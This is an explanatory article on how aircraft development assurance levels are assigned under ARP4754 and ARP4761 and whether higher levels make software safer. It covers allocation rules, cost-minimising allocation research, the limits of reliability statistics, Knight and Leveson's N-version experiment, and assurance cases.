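
Each column contains an A and a C, as Option 1 requires. But mistakes in the brake software and the reverser requirements, both developed at level C, could together cause the aircraft to lose all deceleration. Beland tells engineers to check these mixed pairs and reassign the levels if a pair breaks the general rule. Here they could assign A to both the brake requirements and the brake software, and C to everything for the reversers.

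### Why a level can be split only once

A company seems able to get from level A to level C by applying the table twice. It can first split a level A function into two functions at B. For the items within each of those functions, the row for hazardous failure conditions allows two independent items at C in place of one at B. The company would then have four items at C and none higher, even though their joint failure would be catastrophic.

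Software specialists from the certification authorities worried that the draft would let engineers lower the levels by dividing a function repeatedly. Beland replied that the text does not permit this. However many times engineers divide the function, the failure condition is still catastrophic, so they must stay in the table's row for catastrophic failure conditions. Among the four items, either one must be at A or two must be at B, and none can be below C. In a humorous slide called "DALgebra", Beland showed the mistake of treating the levels as terms in an equation and substituting until an A has become a B, a D and two Cs.

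The same limit applies to integration. Even if two items are at level B, engineers still develop and integrate the overall function at level A. In Beland's words, two level Bs "don't easily make a Level A function". For example, a team could build a sound command program and a sound monitor but connect them so that the monitor's signal never reaches the brakes. Each program would still pass its own tests, because the mistake is in how they are connected.

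Beland also denied that the rules were meant to endorse N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification. These versions could have item independence but would share any mistake in the specification.

### Simple parts and protective functions

Some parts are simple enough to test completely. Beland's examples include relays, valves, mechanical parts and simple logic devices. If engineers have validated the requirements for such a part and have fully tested or analysed it against the relevant failure conditions, they can treat the result as equivalent to level A.

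One such case in the flap example is the sensors that measure the position of the lever pilots use to set the flaps. A design mistake common to all the sensors could move the flaps without a command, which is catastrophic, and nothing in the system would contain the mistake. The Certification Management Team is still not concerned about it, because the sensors are simple and can be fully tested.

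A company has to show that a part is simple, and the authorities suggest that a part is not simple if showing this takes an extensive investigation. They also warn against dividing a complex system into pieces so small that each one looks free of mistakes. A single filter in a flight control program may be easy to test, but mistakes in a complex system often lie in how the pieces interact.

Protective functions need separate treatment because they matter only when an outside event, such as a fire or windshear, occurs. A failed fire extinguishing system, for example, has no immediate effect unless there is a fire. The draft therefore lets engineers consider the event's probability when they set the function's level. It includes a chart relating the two, with levels from A to C and separate lines for catastrophic and hazardous failure conditions. This is consistent with the subcommittee's objection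 to linking levels with probabilities, because the chart uses the probability of the outside event, not the probability of a software mistake.

The level must also reflect how much safety margin the aircraft loses without the protection. Engineers may not use this approach for situations that an airline plans to fly in, such as automatic landings. A protective function can also do harm by acting when there is no threat, so engineers must classify that failure condition too and apply the ordinary rules to it.

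### How the design can change the levels

Engineers first assign levels to a planned architecture, relying on claims about parts that nobody has built yet. Each claim of independence becomes a requirement for the people who design those parts. According to a contents list of the 2010 edition, *ARP-4754A ==> Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems (2010)*, recording these requirements is one objective of the safety assessment.

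Information also has to go back up. Suppose a programmer adds a filter that ignores sudden changes in wheel speed for half a second, to stop electrical noise from disturbing the brakes. The filter doesn't come from a higher-level requirement, so it is a derived requirement. Half a second of delay could matter on a wet runway, even though the programmer may see it as a detail, and only people who know the whole aircraft can judge that. The 2010 edition requires teams to explain, justify and validate derived requirements, and it describes how hardware and software teams pass information back to the system engineers.

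After engineers assign levels to items, Beland tells them to report the items back to the people responsible for the system and the aircraft, in case the detailed design has made two supposedly independent functions share something. Suppose a company has assigned level B to both the wheel brakes and the thrust reversers, based on the loss of deceleration alone. Later, both suppliers decide to use the same program to detect whether the aircraft is on the ground. If that program wrongly reports that the aircraft is still flying, neither system will work on landing. The fault tree now has a functional failure set whose only member is the ground-sensing program. That program needs level A unless the company restores the claimed independence by giving one of the systems its own way to detect the ground.

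ARP4761A gives engineers a method called common mode analysis for finding such links. They list the claims of independence that the safety assessment depends on, then check each one against a questionnaire about possible shared causes. The Certification Management Team found that the method gave limited help with development errors. For catastrophic failure conditions, the team therefore recommends assessing these errors separately and in more detail, early enough to change the architecture.

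Its flap example shows how a set can look safer than it is. The command lane and the monitor lane each send out the flap position, and the error fault tree lists a wrong output from each lane as a separate member of a set. But both lanes use the same type of custom chip, and a single mistake in the chip's design could corrupt both outputs in the same way, so the set really has only one member.

In this case the designers do not need a different chip, because the data carry a check code that lets the flight control system detect the corruption, reject the data and use a safe default value. A mistake in the chip can still happen, but it can no longer cause the catastrophic failure condition. Another set in the example has two members that both depend on the processor in the monitor lane, so an engineer who only counted members would credit that design with a backup it may not have.

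If engineers draw a flight control computer as one box in the tree, they may miss that its main and backup control modes use the same logic. The authorities want control laws, ground-sensing logic and monitors to appear separately. They also recommend searching from the bottom up, starting with shared resources, because engineers can overlook these resources when they start from the failure condition.

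### What the 2023 revisions changed

The general principles for assigning levels stayed in ARP4754B when the detailed procedure moved to ARP4761A. Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained* points out that a company using the new editions needs both documents to justify its levels. The committee limited ARP4754B mainly to changes that kept it consistent with ARP4761A, and left larger changes for a future revision C.

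ARP4761A has an appendix on FDALs and IDALs. It also defines the PASA, which the 1996 edition did not, according to Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure*. Its guidance on fault trees now covers trees built from possible sources of error, to help engineers assign levels. DMD Solutions' *Release of ARP4754B* lists two newer methods that ARP4761A describes in full. In model-based safety analysis, engineers use a model of the system to work out how failures combine. In cascading effects analysis, they trace how a failure in one system spreads to others.

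Published examples of the aircraft-level step are still appearing. In May 2026, EUROCAE's *ED-300A Guidance on conducting an AFHA and PASA for a VTOL* (2026) added a PASA to an existing hazard assessment example for an aircraft that takes off and lands vertically. Functions on these aircraft are highly integrated, so engineers have to look for more shared parts before they can claim two functions are independent.

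## Why can the same component need different levels in different systems?

A component's required level depends on what happens to the aircraft when the component goes wrong, and on which other parts would limit the damage. Both can differ between systems even when the component is identical. Even when engineers know the whole system, the rules often permit several levels for the same component, and the company chooses among them, usually based on cost.

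### One computer in four settings

In a hypothetical example, a supplier sells identical copies of a control computer that reads sensor signals, runs a program and switches other equipment on and off. The computer is too complex to test exhaustively. For simplicity, the whole computer can count as one item.

An aircraft maker uses the computer to open the vents of a fuel tank. Pressure in the tank rises on every climb, and if the vents stay shut, the tank bursts and destroys the aircraft. Nothing else can release the pressure, so the computer needs level A. Adding a second copy of the computer would not lower the required level, because the copy would contain the same development errors.

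The maker then adds a backup way to release the pressure, with its own requirements, hardware and software, and develops it to level A. A mistake in the computer is now catastrophic only if the backup also fails. Under Option 1, the computer can drop to level C, provided its misbehaviour has no worse than major effects when the backup works. If opening the vents at the wrong moment were hazardous, the computer would need level B. Bieber and colleagues point out that the most severe failure condition an item contributes to does not always constrain its level most.

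On another aircraft, the same computer runs the cabin fans, and its failure could at most make passengers uncomfortable. That is a minor failure condition, so the computer needs level D. On a fourth aircraft, it switches the seat-back screens on and off and cannot affect any other equipment, so it needs only level E.

| Use of the computer | Worst effect of a mistake in it | Independent backup | Lowest level allowed |
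|---|---|---|---|
| Tank vents | Catastrophic | None | A |
| Tank vents | Catastrophic, if the backup is also wrong | Yes, at level A | C |
| Cabin fans | Minor | None | D |
| Seat-back screens | No safety effect | None | E |

The computer's circuit and program stayed the same in all of these cases. Adding the backup changed the architecture but not the hazard. Moving the computer to the fans or the screens changed the hazard.

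Parts of the same screen can also need different levels. *Engineering Annotations* (2022), a paper on documenting the design of interactive systems, describes a possible replacement for a cockpit control panel, with the left side at level A and the right side at level C. Pilots use the left side to enter the barometer setting, which altimeters need to convert air pressure into height. A button on the left could look and work just like one on the right and still need stricter development. If a single routine drew the buttons on both sides, it would need level A, because its mistakes could affect the barometer setting.

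The required level also depends on the type of aircraft. According to ASTM's *New Practice for Proportional Application of Development Assurance on Aircraft*, a standards project, "lower-level" aircraft are currently exempt from development assurance considerations, so a computer that needs level A on an airliner might face no such requirement on a simpler aircraft. Regulators have noticed complex technology reaching these aircraft and see a possible gap.

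A component's level depends on which other parts must go wrong with it to cause a failure condition, and a redesign can change those combinations. Designers often change an architecture for reasons unrelated to the quality of any one component. SAE's example of the S18 airliner starts with one brake control unit and one hydraulic circuit, and the designers duplicate both after a preliminary safety assessment. They then replace the two control units with one two-channel unit, because it is cheaper and easier to maintain, and later rearrange the hydraulics to meet a requirement they had missed. In *Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System*, Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues did not assign assurance levels, but they built formal models of all four designs and found that the flaw that prompted the last change affected more of them than SAE had reported.

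### Why one design can have several valid answers

Bieber and colleagues give an example in which even the layout stays the same. A left sensor and a right sensor each send data to a left display and a right display, over four links in total. Losing the data on both displays is hazardous, and eleven minimal cut sets lead to it. One consists of both displays, another of both sensors, and another of all four links.

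Suppose the left sensor, the left display and the links from the left sensor are all independent of their counterparts on the right. Each of the eleven sets contains at least one part from each side, so engineers can put everything on the left at level B and everything on the right at level D, do the reverse, or put all eight parts at level C. The left sensor could therefore be at B, C or D in the same design with the same hazard.

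Now suppose that all four links use the same communication protocol. A mistake in the protocol could disable every link at once, so the links are not independent. All four then need level B, although they carry the same data between the same places.

When the rules allow several combinations of levels, a company has a reason to prefer the cheapest. Independent checking adds to the cost of the higher levels. Sorokos lists 30 software objectives that require independent checking at level A, 18 at B, 5 at C and 2 at D.

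Sorokos and colleagues write the choice as a constrained minimisation, a problem in which one looks for the lowest total that still satisfies a list of conditions. If x₁ to xₙ are the levels of the items and each level has a cost, the problem is to minimise

cost(x₁) + cost(x₂) + … + cost(xₙ)

while every functional failure set satisfies Option 1 or Option 2. The formula takes for granted that the members of each set are independent.

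Adding costs to the earlier example of four parts narrows the choice. The illustrative costs are 50 for level A, 40 for B, 20 for C, 5 for D and 0 for E.

Part 1 has to be at level A, for 50, and part 4 can stay at level C, for 20. Either part 2 or part 3 can be at A with the other at C, for a total of 70, or both can be at B, for a total of 80.

| Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Total cost |
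|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | A | C | 140 |
| A | A | C | C | 140 |
| A | B | B | C | 150 |

Two allocations tie for the lowest cost, one with part 2 at level C and the other with it at level A. The hazards, design and costs don't determine which level part 2 should have, so somebody has to choose.

The result also depends heavily on the costs. One part at A and one at C are cheaper than two at B only if moving from B to A costs less than moving from C to B, and in the example those steps cost 10 and 20. If level A cost 70 instead of 50, the allocation with two Bs would cost 170 and the others would each cost 180, so the higher price of engineering work would move part 2 to B.

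The two options may cost about the same. By Umer's counts of DO-178C objectives, one program at level A and one at level C have 133 objectives between them, and two programs at level B have 138. By Sorokos's figures, 35 of the 133 require independence, compared with 36 of the 138. Some objectives take more work than others, so a company would need its own cost data to choose well.

### How researchers search for the cheapest levels

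Sorokos and colleagues also tried their method on a simplified wheel brake system with 14 elements, adapted from ARP4761. The system has a green hydraulic circuit for normal braking and a blue one that takes over when pressure in the green circuit drops. They assumed the system needed level A, which gives the most possibilities to search, and noted that the real level might be lower.

Sorokos lists fifteen functional failure sets for this system. The control unit, the power supply and the selector valve, which switches between the circuits, each form a set alone. The other twelve are pairs. Engineers can assign levels to a pair in three efficient ways (A and C, C and A, or B and B), so twelve pairs give 3¹² = 531,441 candidate allocations. Checking all of them took about 15 minutes. Many of these candidates must be duplicates, because the pairs contain only ten different parts, and ten parts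 with three possible levels each have at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 distinct allocations.

In the cheapest allocations, the three parts that each form a set alone are at level A, as is the brake pedal position sensor. The sensor belongs to three pairs, so putting it at A allows its three partners to drop to C. The remaining nine pairs match each of three blue hydraulic parts with each of three green ones. Sorokos shows the blue parts at A and the green parts at C, for a total cost of 210. Swapping the two circuits costs the same, while putting all six parts at B costs 240. The listed sets and costs appear to leave only these two cheapest allocations, although Sorokos describes them as numerous.

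The example tests a search method and isn't a recommendation for real brakes, whose pumps and valves may not need assurance levels at all. Sorokos ran a faster method, tabu search, 100 times. It moves between similar allocations and avoids returning to recent ones. Every run reached the lowest cost, on average within about 7 milliseconds. Larger designs need a shortcut like this because the number of possible allocations grows so quickly. An exhaustive search of the same brake system took three days under the rules for cars, which let engineers divide levels more freely.

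Sorokos and colleagues relied on the system model to include any causes that parts share. In *DALculus*, Bieber and colleagues instead had a program work out which parts need to be independent. They split the task into two problems:

1. Find the smallest number of independent pairs of items that gives every minimal cut set enough mutually independent members.
2. Using those pairs, find the valid levels with the lowest total, counting A as 3, B as 2, C as 1 and D as 0.

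The researchers minimised the number of independent pairs because independence is expensive. Making two fuel displays independent might mean using a computer screen for one and an electromechanical gauge for the other, and sometimes only one suitable technology exists. In the example with two sensors and two displays, the researchers' own solution used 16 independent pairs, making each of the four left parts independent of each of the four right parts, while the solver found a solution with only 7. Solving the problems in this order could still miss a cheaper design if a few extra independent pairs would have allowed much lower levels.

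The largest system tested was a flight control system with 3,746 minimal cut sets. The solver took about half a second in total. Even the smallest solution needed 903 independent pairs, and engineers would have to justify each one. The worst valid allocation the solver found had a level total of 183. The best had a total of 168 under Option 1 and 155 under Option 2, and the Option 2 total is about 15% lower than the worst.

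Users of the tool can also require or forbid independence between two items, or set a maximum level for an item. A company that wanted to use an existing level C program could cap it at C and see whether the rest of the system could compensate. If so, the designer would in effect have chosen the program's level and fitted the other levels around it.

The formal theory also depends on an interpretation of the standard. Its rule that a catastrophic set needs three independent members, which puzzled Sorokos, comes from a separate kind of safety requirement, which sets the smallest number of faults that may cause a failure condition. For major and hazardous failure conditions, the theory requires two. The paper presents this as an interpretation and mentions a plan to check it with industry and the authorities. Under this interpretation, the four-part example above has no valid allocation, because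 one of its catastrophic sets has a single member. The published table would put that member at level A.

CRIStAL (2014), a computing laboratory in Lille, published the rules of a competition for programs that allocate assurance levels, which gave each program up to 15 minutes per problem. ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory where *DALculus* originated, has released its tool, DalCulator, as open-source software. Lanzani, Uliano and Scattolini (2024) used DalCulator in *Integration of Commonalities in the Paradigm of Model-Based Safety Analysis in Aerospace* to compare a flight control design with two control units to one with three.

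Lanzani and colleagues found that the sensors could share as few as four signal converters in the two-unit design, and six in the three-unit design, without creating a single point of failure. The three-unit design had 1,607 pairs of components that needed to be independent, compared with 657 in the two-unit design. The researchers deferred the tool's level-assignment function to future work, so their study is evidence that the tool helps with questions of independence, but not that companies use it to set levels.

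### In what sense a level is undefined without a system

The hazard assessment identifies the failure conditions and classifies them by severity. The architecture determines the functional failure sets and which of their members are independent. Together, these determine which allocations of levels are valid. The company selects one of these allocations, which sets the level required for each item. An item's development assurance level therefore depends on the hazards and architecture of the system it is used in, and partly on the designer's choice.

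Knowing the system can be enough to determine one part's level but not another's. In the four-part example, part 1 must be at level A in every valid allocation. Part 2 can be at A, B or C, and more hazard analysis would not narrow that range unless it changed the failure sets or their classes. A supplier could not know part 2's level until the company designing the system chose it.

Without a system, there are no failure sets, so the minimisation has no conditions to satisfy. The cheapest solution is to assign level E to every item, at a total cost of zero. This doesn't show that the items are harmless, because it follows only from leaving out the hazards.

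The control computer on a supplier's shelf has no required level, because four buyers could correctly arrive at A, C, D and E respectively. Its level is undefined rather than unknown, unlike the weight of a pump that nobody has weighed.

Many facts about that computer can be established without knowing where it will be installed. Suppose testers give it a fixed list of 10,000 input combinations and find three wrong outputs. That error rate depends on the computer and the test, not on whether the computer ends up controlling tank vents or seat-back screens. The testers can also measure how quickly it responds, and an auditor can check which DO-178C objectives its developer has met. But none of these results shows how a wrong output would affect an aircraft. An output that wrongly stays off could burst a fuel tank in one installation and leave a screen dark in another.

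The supplier can still pick a level in advance and develop the computer to it, but that level depends on an assumption about a future system. The people who build that system have to check whether the assumption holds.

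## Does a higher level make a component safer?

A higher level probably makes a component safer, but nobody has measured by how much. People often confuse the claim that more rigorous development leaves fewer dangerous mistakes in a component with the claim that each level corresponds to a probability of failure. Under the second claim, level A software would fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion flight hours.

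The claim about fewer mistakes is easy to believe. In the braking example, an extra test required for level A exposed a reversed check that the level B tests missed. The claim about probability is much weaker. DO-178C itself rejects it, warning that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate" (quoted in Daniels and Tudor, 2022, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*).

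### The dispute over what a level promises

A table in EASA's guidance for large aeroplanes matches each severity class with a probability limit. In 2016 the agency proposed adding a row for assurance levels, so that level A would appear in the same column as "extremely improbable". A note under the table stated that the levels and the probabilities were not directly correlated. EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017) contains the 58 comments that followed.

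Airbus agreed that the rigour of development should match the severity of the failure conditions, but it refused to treat a level as a "safety objective", the guidance's term for targets such as the probability limits. It called the idea "brand new". Boeing considered the addition unnecessary and warned that readers might infer a relationship between a failure's probability and its level. Thales pointed out that a level belongs to a function or an item, not to a failure condition. It feared that the new row would seem to forbid permitted combinations, such as two items at level B and two at level C for a catastrophic failure condition. Textron Aviation argued that the regulation doesn't mention development errors, so EASA should amend it first.

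The proposal also had supporters. GE Aviation said the wording was in line with accepted practice. A commenter identified as "UoY", probably the University of York, especially liked the note. According to this commenter, companies that have done their development assurance work ask how much it counts toward their probability target, then try to convert the level into a number. The commenter called this "theoretically and practically incorrect" and reported knowing of several real cases.

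EASA withdrew the row and the note because the subject was too controversial for a routine update. Instead, it adopted wording from Airbus and Thales under which the level should be commensurate with severity and companies can take credit for the system's architecture. EASA didn't retract its view that, for development errors, a target such as "extremely improbable" becomes a level of confidence in the development process.

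The participants in this exchange disagreed about the official status of a level, and none of them argued that level A software has a failure rate of one in a billion. But EASA's position leaves open how much confidence level A provides and how anyone could check.

### Why testing cannot supply the number

Suppose a component fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−λt). To show with 99% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ, testers need a failure-free run so long that a worse component would have had less than a 1% chance of surviving it:

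e^(−λt) = 0.01, so t = ln(100) ÷ λ ≈ 4.6 ÷ λ

For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, this is about 4.6 billion hours, or 525,000 years. Daniels and Tudor reproduce a table with the same figure from IEC 61508, a safety standard used in other industries.

The table below applies the formula to each severity class. The last column uses the earlier hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

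| Class | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet to fly them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 1,500 years |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 46 million | 15 years |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | 8 weeks |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 4,600 | Half a day |

Statistical testing is realistic for the milder failure classes but not for catastrophic failures. If the fleet flew for 30 years without a catastrophic software failure, its 90 million hours would support a claimed failure rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, still some 50 times higher than the target. By then the aircraft would be due for retirement.

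One possible shortcut is to extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as engineers fix it. Butler and Finelli tried this in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using data from an earlier experiment. One program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

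*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what the tester believed beforehand. For a tester who starts with no opinion, the probability that a program survives another *t* hours after *t₀* hours without failure is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. A tester who wants to be confident of much more than that has to be nearly convinced before the test begins.

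Even a perfect record for a development process gives only limited support for that prior conviction, and this is the most important point for assurance levels. Littlewood and Strigini considered a method that had produced a sufficiently reliable product every time in *n* attempts. If we again start with no opinion, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product will fall short. This calculation is generous because it assumes the company knows that all ten earlier products met such an extreme target, which it rarely could.

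Daniels and Tudor object to the whole approach. They argue that a constant failure rate describes software poorly, because software's behaviour depends on stored data and on its surroundings. Their example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would run without failure for 35,040 hours, until the end of 28 February 2020, and fail the next day. If they are right, the hours in the table above do not rule out a later failure, however many aircraft flew them.

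Faster computers have helped less than one might expect. In a follow-up article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers can simulate far more operation than they could in 1990. But the result of a simulation depends on whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

The two sides draw opposite lessons from this. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini summarised the DO-178 approach as requiring a very low failure probability and then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification" because nobody could prove that probability. Some people called this summary a caricature. Others used the same mathematics to defend the standard, arguing that the committee was right not to ask for a number nobody can demonstrate.

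The argument for asking for a software failure rate anyway is that the uncertainty remains whether or not anyone writes it down. If a risk assessment for a whole aircraft depends on software failing less than once in a billion hours, and nobody can show that it does, then the assessment's result is unproven too. One alternative is to design the system to depend less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft British nuclear guidance under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

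In 2011 they suggested a better way to interpret good development practice. Reviews, tests and proofs aim to remove every mistake, so they are evidence that a program may be perfect, meaning that it never causes a dangerous failure, rather than direct evidence of a particular failure rate.

At a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the hypothetical fleet has about a 9% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in 90 million hours. An engineer who was 91% sure that the software was perfect could put the chance of such a failure at no more than 9% for the whole life of the fleet. Being 91% sure sounds far more attainable than showing a failure rate of one in a billion, but if the engineer is wrong, the failure rate could be anything, and the first accident could happen in the first week. There is also no agreed figure for how sure level A should make anyone that software is perfect.

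### Do separately written programs fail separately?

The assignment rules can allow lower levels for programs that separate teams develop in different ways. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of whether that is enough.

Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't filter out the same mistakes from every program.

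Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been tested several million times. Each case represented an unusual event, and they estimated that a million of these events corresponded to about 20 years of real operation.

Most of the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. Given the programs' individual failure rates, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times if failures were independent. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together. The researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, but the evidence was much stronger than that level requires, because the observed count was about 100 standard deviations above the expected one.

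Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand afterwards. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. About half of the faults affected two or more programs. The shared faults appeared at both universities, and Knight and Leveson didn't think any came from the specification.

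Programs can fail together more often than their individual failure rates suggest, even if their programmers make mistakes independently. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being harder than others. Suppose that 99% of inputs are so easy that no program fails on them, and that every program has a 1% chance of failing on each of the rest. Each program then fails on one in 10,000 inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of all inputs, or one in a million. Multiplying their overall failure rates would give one in 100 million.

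### The argument over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the problem was small, that the programmers were students working on a class project, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They believed a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults, and cited a UCLA study in which six versions contained 82 faults before acceptance, only two of which were identical.

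Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA study had counted faults, not simultaneous failures. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different mistakes, so counting identical faults doesn't test independence. They also noted that the UCLA programmers were students too. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

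Knight and Leveson's strongest evidence came from an experiment by a NASA-led team that included one of their critics, John Kelly. The team collected 20 programs from four universities, using a process closely related to the one at UCLA, and ran them on 921,000 cases. It also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. That finding makes it hard to blame the original result on careless students, although neither experiment involved professional avionics developers working under DO-178.

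Extra versions can still help. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single program failed on average on about 700 cases in a million, while a group of three programs that voted on each answer failed on about 40, roughly a 17-fold improvement. Daniels and Tudor cite a separate analysis of the same data by Les Hatton, which put the improvement at five to nine times. Either would be welcome in practice, but if programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on about one case in a million, a more than 600-fold improvement.

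### How much shared failures cost

The effect is easiest to see with two channels, either of which can keep the aircraft safe. Suppose each fails once in 10,000 demands. If they fail independently, both fail once in 100 million. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that also makes the other channel fail:

- Shared failures: 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁶
- Separate failures that happen to coincide: (0.95 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁹

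The total is about five in a million, almost all of it from shared causes.

| Share of failures in common | Probability that both channels fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million | Same |
| 0.01% | 2 in 100 million | 2 times higher |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 100 times higher |
| 5% | 5 in a million | 500 times higher |

Sharing one failure in 10,000 is enough to double the risk. If each channel became ten times more reliable but still shared 5% of its failures, the pair would become only ten times more reliable, instead of the 100 times it would gain if the channels shared no failures.

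Engineers would struggle to detect this dependence by testing. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours but, because of shared mistakes, fail together once in ten million hours. That is about a thousand times more often than if their failures were independent. A 100-year test would still most likely end without a joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the programs were independent.

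### Does this undermine the assignment rules?

Defenders of the standards can reasonably reply that engineers who follow the rules don't multiply failure probabilities for software, so none would claim the figure of one in 100 million. The rules also require a search for shared causes and integration at the full level, and Beland denied that they endorse N-version programming. Garmin pointed out in its comments to EASA that ARP4754A keeps the work of establishing independence at level A when a catastrophic failure condition is involved.

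The experiment is also a poor model of wheel brakes backed up by thrust reversers. Those systems do different things using different information, which should give their developers fewer chances to make the same mistake. All 27 students solved the same problem from the same specification, so their programs would not have had functional independence.

But the reply doesn't cover programming mistakes that teams have in common. Two teams that work from one set of level A requirements may still develop their programs at level B, and Knight and Leveson found shared mistakes among teams that programmed separately from the same requirements. Level B development is much stricter than a class project and would probably have caught some of them. It is less clear whether it catches shared mistakes as well as individual ones. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing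 was unlikely to find the faults that caused simultaneous failures, perhaps because people who write tests overlook the same difficult cases as people who write programs.

A second channel can add more protection if it is very simple. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby have studied pairs in which one channel is "possibly perfect". Suppose a complicated main channel fails once in 10,000 demands, and experts give its simple backup a one in 100 chance of containing any dangerous mistake. Both can fail together only if the backup contains a mistake, so the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶, as long as a flawed backup doesn't make failures of the main channel more likely. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of how often the two fail on the same input. The result supports the certification authorities' preference for a backup that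 is simpler than the main function.

Regulators have also disagreed about how far to trust assurance without a backup. Daniels and Tudor report that at a meeting one of them attended, EASA said it would not accept development and quality assurance as the only protection against a shared mistake that disables all the flight controls. The FAA took a different view. Work to harmonise their positions led to the advice described earlier, to combine careful development with a design that tolerates mistakes.

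Writing several versions of a program has become cheap. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun using large language models to produce many programs from one specification. Cost was previously a major obstacle, since *N* versions cost about *N* times as much as one. But lower costs don't prevent shared mistakes, and programs written by one model might have more in common than programs written by 27 students. Repeating the 1986 experiment with models in place of the students could test this.

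### What experience in service adds

Airliners have flown with software developed under DO-178 for decades, and the FAA considers aircraft designed under its safety approach to have been acceptably safe. This record supports the approach as a whole, but it is little evidence of what the levels contribute, because the accident rate depends on which functions the software controls, what backups it has, and whether pilots recover from a failure before it does any harm. Level A software controls different functions from level D software and tends to have more backups.

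To isolate the effect of a level, researchers would need to compare similar programs developed at different levels. One attempt involved the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft. In the mid-1990s, analysts examined its level A and level B software using static analysis, which looks for mistakes in code without running it. Andy German, then at the British defence company QinetiQ, later compared the two levels in the journal *Crosstalk*. Critics of the standard have used his comparison to question whether level A adds much.

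Dewi Daniels, who worked on the analysis, rejects that reading. In a post quoted in the System Safety mailing list's *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019), Daniels says that time pressure forced the team to examine the code before anyone had tested it. Much of the extra work at level A is more thorough testing, so a comparison made before testing would miss its benefit. Another post on the list says that the team examined only level A and B software, because analysing everything would have cost too much. The data therefore can't show whether either level is better than C or D, and the largest jump in the number of objectives is between D and C.

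Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that there was still "little hard evidence" that the practices in safety standards improve the chances of success. They called this a missed opportunity, because two decades of projects could have provided the data. Nobody had collected figures on how often engineers had "proved" a property of a program that turned out to be false.

Accident investigations show a different limit. *Identify Safety Issues in Integration of Complex Digital Systems* (Wilkinson, Hall and colleagues, 2020) reviewed accidents and incidents for the FAA in which a problem in one system spread to others. In 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent data with false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight control system didn't adequately check whether the data were plausible and pitched the nose down. Fifty-three people went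 to hospital, 12 of them with serious injuries.

Wilkinson and colleagues found that in cases like this, the systems that receive bad data typically respond as their designers specified. The requirements are incomplete, so checking the software against them more rigorously only makes a team more certain that it does what they specify, even though that is the wrong thing. DO-178C can't solve this alone because it starts from the system requirements. Validation under ARP4754 is supposed to catch such gaps. The review shows that a high level for an item doesn't protect against incomplete requirements, but it doesn't show what proportion of accidents they help cause, because Wilkinson and colleagues chose cases that fitted this pattern.

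### Asking for an argument instead of a process

Some researchers, including Rushby, John McDermid of the University of York and Michael Holloway of NASA, want developers or standards to state explicitly why the evidence justifies believing that a system is safe. A document that does this is called an assurance case. An assurance case for the brakes might claim that the software never applies them after V1 without a command from the pilots. It would then give the reasons for believing that claim, such as test results, a proof about the code and an analysis of the sensors, and list every assumption those reasons depend on.

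The DO-178C objectives contain an argument of this kind, but the standard leaves most of it unstated. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* set out to reconstruct it. Once the argument is written down, a reviewer can ask which claim a particular test supports and what would happen if an assumption were false. A reviewer with only a list of 71 objectives can easily check that the work is complete, but will find it harder to judge whether it was the right work for the system.

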